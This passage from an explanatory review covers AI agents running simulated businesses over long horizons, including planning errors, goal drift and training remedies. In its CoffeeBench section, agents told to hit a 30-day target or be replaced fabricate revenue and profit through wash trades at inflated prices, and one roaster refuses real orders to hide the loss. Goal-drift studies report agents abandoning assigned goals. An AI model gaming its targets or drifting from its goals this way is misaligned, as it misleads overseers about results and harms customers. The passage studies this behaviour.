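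On day 282, another agent, Qwen3.7-Max, wrongly believed that the simulation would end on day 285, so it stopped filling empty places in its shop with 83 days left. It noticed the error only after day 285 had passed. Its decision would have been sensible three days before the real end, so the fault lay in its belief about the date, although an observer who saw only the empty places might have called it short-sighted.

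Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) blame similar problems for agents' results in *RetailBench*, a simulated supermarket where only a few of the seven models tested survived all 180 days. The researchers found that agents gathered too little evidence, made superficial decisions and lacked a consistent long-term policy.

### Orders for goods that aren't there

Some failures can be explained without reference to the future. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), one agent manages 20 vending machines and a shared warehouse for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. Orders take about three days to reach the warehouse, and each day's restocking costs 35 yuan for every machine a worker visits.

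| Who ran the machines | Average final assets (yuan) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,000 |
| Rule-based baseline | 211,000 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 92,000 |

The baseline restocks every week based on recent sales and delivery times. Of the five models, only GPT-6.1 Sol ever beat the baseline, and it did so in all three of its runs.

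On day 170 of one run, Kimi K3 tried to send 49 batches of goods to its machines. The simulation rejected all of them because the warehouse didn't have enough of those products. The agent had seen that the warehouse held 4,701 items in total but hadn't checked which ones. GLM-5.3-Flash made a smaller mistake of the same kind on day 163, when it asked for four units of a product and only three remained. It corrected the order at once, but submitted the same impossible orders five days later. Its first mistake was an execution error, and the repetition also suggests that the agent hadn't retained what it had learned.

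Claude Sonnet 5.5 left machines empty on about a quarter of all machine-days, even though it had products for them in the warehouse. An impatient agent would hurry to restock, because it has already paid for the goods and a visit can bring in money within days.

In 13 of the 15 runs, daily growth in assets was lower in days 136 to 165 than in days 16 to 45. If the agents had learned from their mistakes, growth should have sped up. Changes in demand and stock could also explain the slowdown, so it doesn't prove that the agents' decisions got worse.

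### Can a bankrupt company have been too patient?

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) put eight companies in the same market for 500 days. Each company started with $500,000, and its agent revised prices, stock, advertising and research every seven days. Across the 27 markets in the main experiment, eight language models and one fixed rule each ran 24 companies.

| Who ran the companies | Average gain or loss | Bankrupt |
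|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$117,000 | 0 of 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$98,000 | 0 of 24 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +$8,000 | 0 of 24 |
| Fixed rule | −$47,000 | 0 of 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$115,000 | 1 of 24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$120,000 | 0 of 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,000 | 3 of 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,000 | 3 of 24 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$435,000 | 9 of 24 |

Only 16 of the 216 companies went bankrupt, but 145 lost money. Much of the spending that can bankrupt these companies pays off late, if at all. A typical research project takes between 45 and 150 days, so an agent that ignored the future would start none. An agent can therefore go bankrupt by investing too much as easily as by investing too little.

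Rivals also affect the result. Yan and colleagues replaced one company's agent with the fixed rule and ran the same market again. Claude Sonnet 5 ended with about $196,000 less with GPT-5.6 Sol in the market than with the rule in its place. It also spent more on product development when it faced GPT-5.6 Sol, possibly in response to a strong competitor. A low balance in a shared market may therefore be due as much to the competition as to the agent.

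### Agents that ignore their own forecasts

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) is the best attempt so far to separate beliefs from actions. Its simulation, SMB Bench, puts an agent in charge of buying fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over 90 days. In 859 runs, only three of 16 models earned more on average than the $6,412 earned by a fixed buying rule.

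For nine of the models, Bansal and colleagues found 136 cases in which the agent had written down how much of a product it expected to sell. In 107 of them, it stocked less than 60 percent of that amount. Wrong forecasts can't fully explain these shortfalls, because the agent didn't follow its forecasts.

Impatience is an unlikely explanation too. Even at the steep yearly rates that Goli and Singh estimated for GPT-4, money due in two weeks loses only 3 to 4 percent of its value. The risk of spoilage or a shortage of cash may have given the agents good reason to buy somewhat less than the forecast. But in another test, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote notes calling for more stock in 50 cases and raised their orders in only eight. When the researchers replayed these episodes with the larger orders from the notes, the businesses' value rose by 1.3 to 2.7 percent of sales.

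In the simulation, the agent also has to choose between money now and money later. When a delivery to a restaurant falls short, the agent can buy a local replacement at about two and a half times the wholesale price. If it doesn't, the restaurant gradually orders less. A restaurant whose deliveries fall 10 percent short for three weeks ends up ordering two thirds less.

In 69 of the 323 runs with customers of this kind, agents connected the falling orders to their own short deliveries. They protected all their customers within three days of writing this down in only 12 of those 69 runs. The other 57 are the most plausible examples of impatience in any of these simulations, since the agents had identified the later cost and didn't promptly pay to avoid it. However, agents also ignored their own notes about restocking, where the payoff was only days away, so the cause in both cases may be a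 failure to act on notes rather than impatience.

Bansal and colleagues also ran each business without the delayed loss of customers. The two versions looked identical on the first day. If agents learned about the loss and responded to it, their protection of customers should have increased more in the version with the loss. From day 14 to day 88, the difference averaged only 1.5 percentage points, and it wasn't reliably above zero for any of the nine models. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon already protected nearly all their customers by day 14, so they had little room to do more. For the other seven models, the main problem was probably failing to notice the link between protection and later losses, because in almost four fifths of the runs the agent never wrote it down.

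### Borrowing profit from next month

In one experiment, agents deliberately moved profit from the future into the present. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee market with two farms, two roasters and two retailers, each run by an agent. In the ordinary 90-day version, agents maximize their own profit, and the researchers saw no misconduct.

They then gave both roasters a target to reach in 30 days and threatened to replace any agent that missed it. GPT-6 Astra, running one roaster, proposed that the two companies sell each other the same goods at absurd prices. When the target was $20,000 in revenue, two copies of GPT-6 Astra each sold the other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, so each recorded $30,000 in sales. The table shows how many of three runs included such a trade.

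| Model running the other roaster | Revenue target | Profit target | Profit target, with stock revalued at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trick helps a company towards its profit target now by lowering its later profit. Each roaster sold the other a kilogram of green coffee for $12,000. The coffee had cost about $7, so each recorded a profit of nearly $12,000. Each kept the kilogram it bought in its accounts as stock worth $12,000. When a company sells that coffee at a normal price or writes it off, it must record a loss of nearly $12,000, which cancels the earlier profit.

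The scheme also led to lost sales. One roaster turned away orders from both retailers because filling them would have used up the overpriced coffee and brought the loss forward.

The agents accepted a long-run cost for a short-run gain, but they may not have been impatient. Under the revenue target, they were told that profit and the company's financial health were irrelevant to their evaluation. The run also ended after 30 days, while the bills for the trades fell due after 90, so even an agent that weighted every scored day equally could have accepted the deal. Missing the target also meant losing the job, which gave an agent that cared about later months a reason to cheat too.

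Running the company for several more months, with a new target each month, would be more informative, because an agent that understood the accounting would then know that each inflated profit made the next target harder to reach. Revaluing the stock made cheating rare, and adding one sentence to the prompt, either a warning about an audit or a ban on fraud, stopped the trades at inflated prices.

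### Why mistakes multiply

Even small execution errors become serious over a long task. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and can't correct mistakes, the number of steps it can complete with a 50 percent chance of success is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

H is about 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy and about 693 at 99.9 percent. The formula comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), which also tested whether accuracy stays constant.

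In one experiment, models received a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model was given a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model needed no plan of its own and no outside knowledge, and there was no payoff to discount. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50 percent within 15 turns.

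Accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers to contain more or fewer mistakes. The model was more likely to get turn 100 wrong when the record contained more mistakes. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record had no mistakes, but they also did worse when it contained errors. This may be because models learn to continue text in a way that fits what came before, including its mistakes.

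This could help explain why some agents in the original Vending-Bench never recovered after one wrong conclusion about a delivery. Every later message added to the confusion already in their message history.

An agent's history can also change its goal, an effect researchers call goal drift. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike and colleagues, 2025), agents traded stocks over more than 100,000 tokens while receiving messages meant to make them abandon their assigned goal. All the agents drifted to some degree, partly because they became more likely to repeat earlier patterns as their history grew.

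Newer models hold on to their goals better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the stock-trading test and found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except the older GPT-4o-mini. But when they let newer models take over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, several continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the experiments.

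In another version, the agent first had to invest in companies with low emissions, then switch to maximizing profit after a takeover. Most models put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the ones they already held. In their messages, the models usually identified the right goal, although the results alone could look like indifference to future profit.

### What helps over long tasks

Some remedies have measured effects, though most experiments change several things at once or cover only a few models.

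Notes help only if the agent records the right things and uses them. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a permanent store of up to 20 notes while they ran online shops for a year. The software deleted old messages whenever the record got too long, and the prompt told the agents exactly when. In 8,647 repeat purchases from honest suppliers, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of negotiating lower prices as the year went on. GPT-5.6 Sol still turned 100,000 yuan into 1.43 million, so an agent can run a profitable business without improving much at negotiation. Every agent had the notes, so this experiment, like YC-Bench, doesn't show how much the notes helped.

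In Sinha and colleagues' word-adding task, deleting the history alone made models less affected by their earlier mistakes. Telling models to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem. Deleting history is riskier in a business, where old messages may contain a supplier's promise or a delivery date, than in this task, where the model needs only the current total.

Reasoning before answering had a larger effect. Qwen3 models trained to reason were no more likely to make a mistake at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong. Reasoning also lets a model do more in one turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add four numbers, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 could add more than 100. In CoffeeBench, six of the eight models earned less at their lowest reasoning setting than at their highest, and the earnings of the two best models fell the most. The other two, Gemini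 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro, earned more at the lowest setting, though their results varied widely between runs.

A change of harness can matter as much as a change of model. In MerchantBench, average final assets were 53 percent higher in the Hermes harness than in a simpler one. Seven of the eight models did better in Hermes, with gains from 12 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 188 percent for Qwen3.7-Max, while Kimi K2.6 did 4 percent worse. Hermes adds planning, memory, code and reusable skills all at once, so we can't tell which of them helped. In CEO-Bench, by contrast, switching to the developers' own coding tools lowered the final balance.

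A clearer prompt can help an agent that has misunderstood its task. Menon and colleagues added a sentence saying that the agent's budget included the stocks it already held. GPT-5-mini then followed its goal consistently, which it hadn't done before, but most other models changed little. The added sentence didn't tell the agent to plan ahead, so the result is weak evidence about whether a general planning prompt would work.

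#### Training on long tasks

A model that learns short tasks perfectly may still fail at longer ones. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) describes a small Qwen3 model that learned to complete every four-step task in its test, but only 25 percent of eight-step tasks and no 16-step tasks. Mistakes carried over from earlier steps only partly explain these failures. When the experimenters supplied a correct history, the model still chose the right action after the fourth step only 69 percent of the time in eight-step tasks and 50 percent in 16-step tasks. Training on tasks as long as the test tasks improved performance.

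*KLong* (2026) reports better results on very long tasks after reinforcement learning in stages with increasingly long time limits. But training can also make agents persist too long. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), an agent trained on shorter records of work solved one simple computer task in five of eight attempts, averaging 13 rounds. An agent trained on records up to twice as long solved it in three of eight, averaging 23 rounds. On another simple task, the second agent often produced a working program, then kept correcting small faults until it broke the program.

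Bansal and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B directly on running a business. They used records from four of their simulated wholesalers, had the model practice starting from days in the middle of other models' runs, and tested it on a wholesaler it had never seen. With the same instructions, the number of times it withdrew protection from customers fell from 5.8 per 90-day run before training to 1.0 after. The share of runs in which it lost more than $10,000 fell from 25 percent to 8 percent. Its average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so the true gain could be zero.

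Training barely changed how often the model recognized that empty shelves hide lost sales, from 85 to 86 percent of cases. It therefore seems to have improved the model's ability to stick to a decision more than its understanding. Training also revealed a new problem, as the model protected its customers but still bought too little stock early on and had to keep paying for expensive replacements.

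### The missing experiment

None of these simulations varies only the delay before a payoff. Bansal and colleagues came closest, but they switched a delayed loss on or off without varying the delay. The marshmallow test by Manakina and colleagues could easily use different waiting times, but its agents have nothing to do except wait. The 50-day version of CEO-Bench shortened the whole simulation, which also changed which investments could pay off. No published study appears to have varied only a payoff's delay inside a long task while holding the agent's forecasts and memory fixed.

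Such an experiment could use the shop from the start of this section. Partway through a long simulation, the agent gets an offer to pay $1,000 and receive $1,500 after 5, 20, 60 or 120 days. The $1,500 is guaranteed, so the agent doesn't need to forecast it. The terms stay visible in every prompt and the money arrives automatically, so the agent has nothing to remember or carry out. The simulation continues well beyond 120 days after the offer, and the agent has enough cash that it doesn't need the $1,000 for anything else.

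An agent that doesn't discount should accept the offer at every delay. Agent B, with k = 0.01, is indifferent at 50 days, so it should accept at 5 and 20 days and refuse at 60 and 120. If an agent accepted every guaranteed offer but refused once it had to estimate the return itself, the problem would be its forecasts. If it accepted but failed to claim the money on the right day, the problem would be its memory or its execution.
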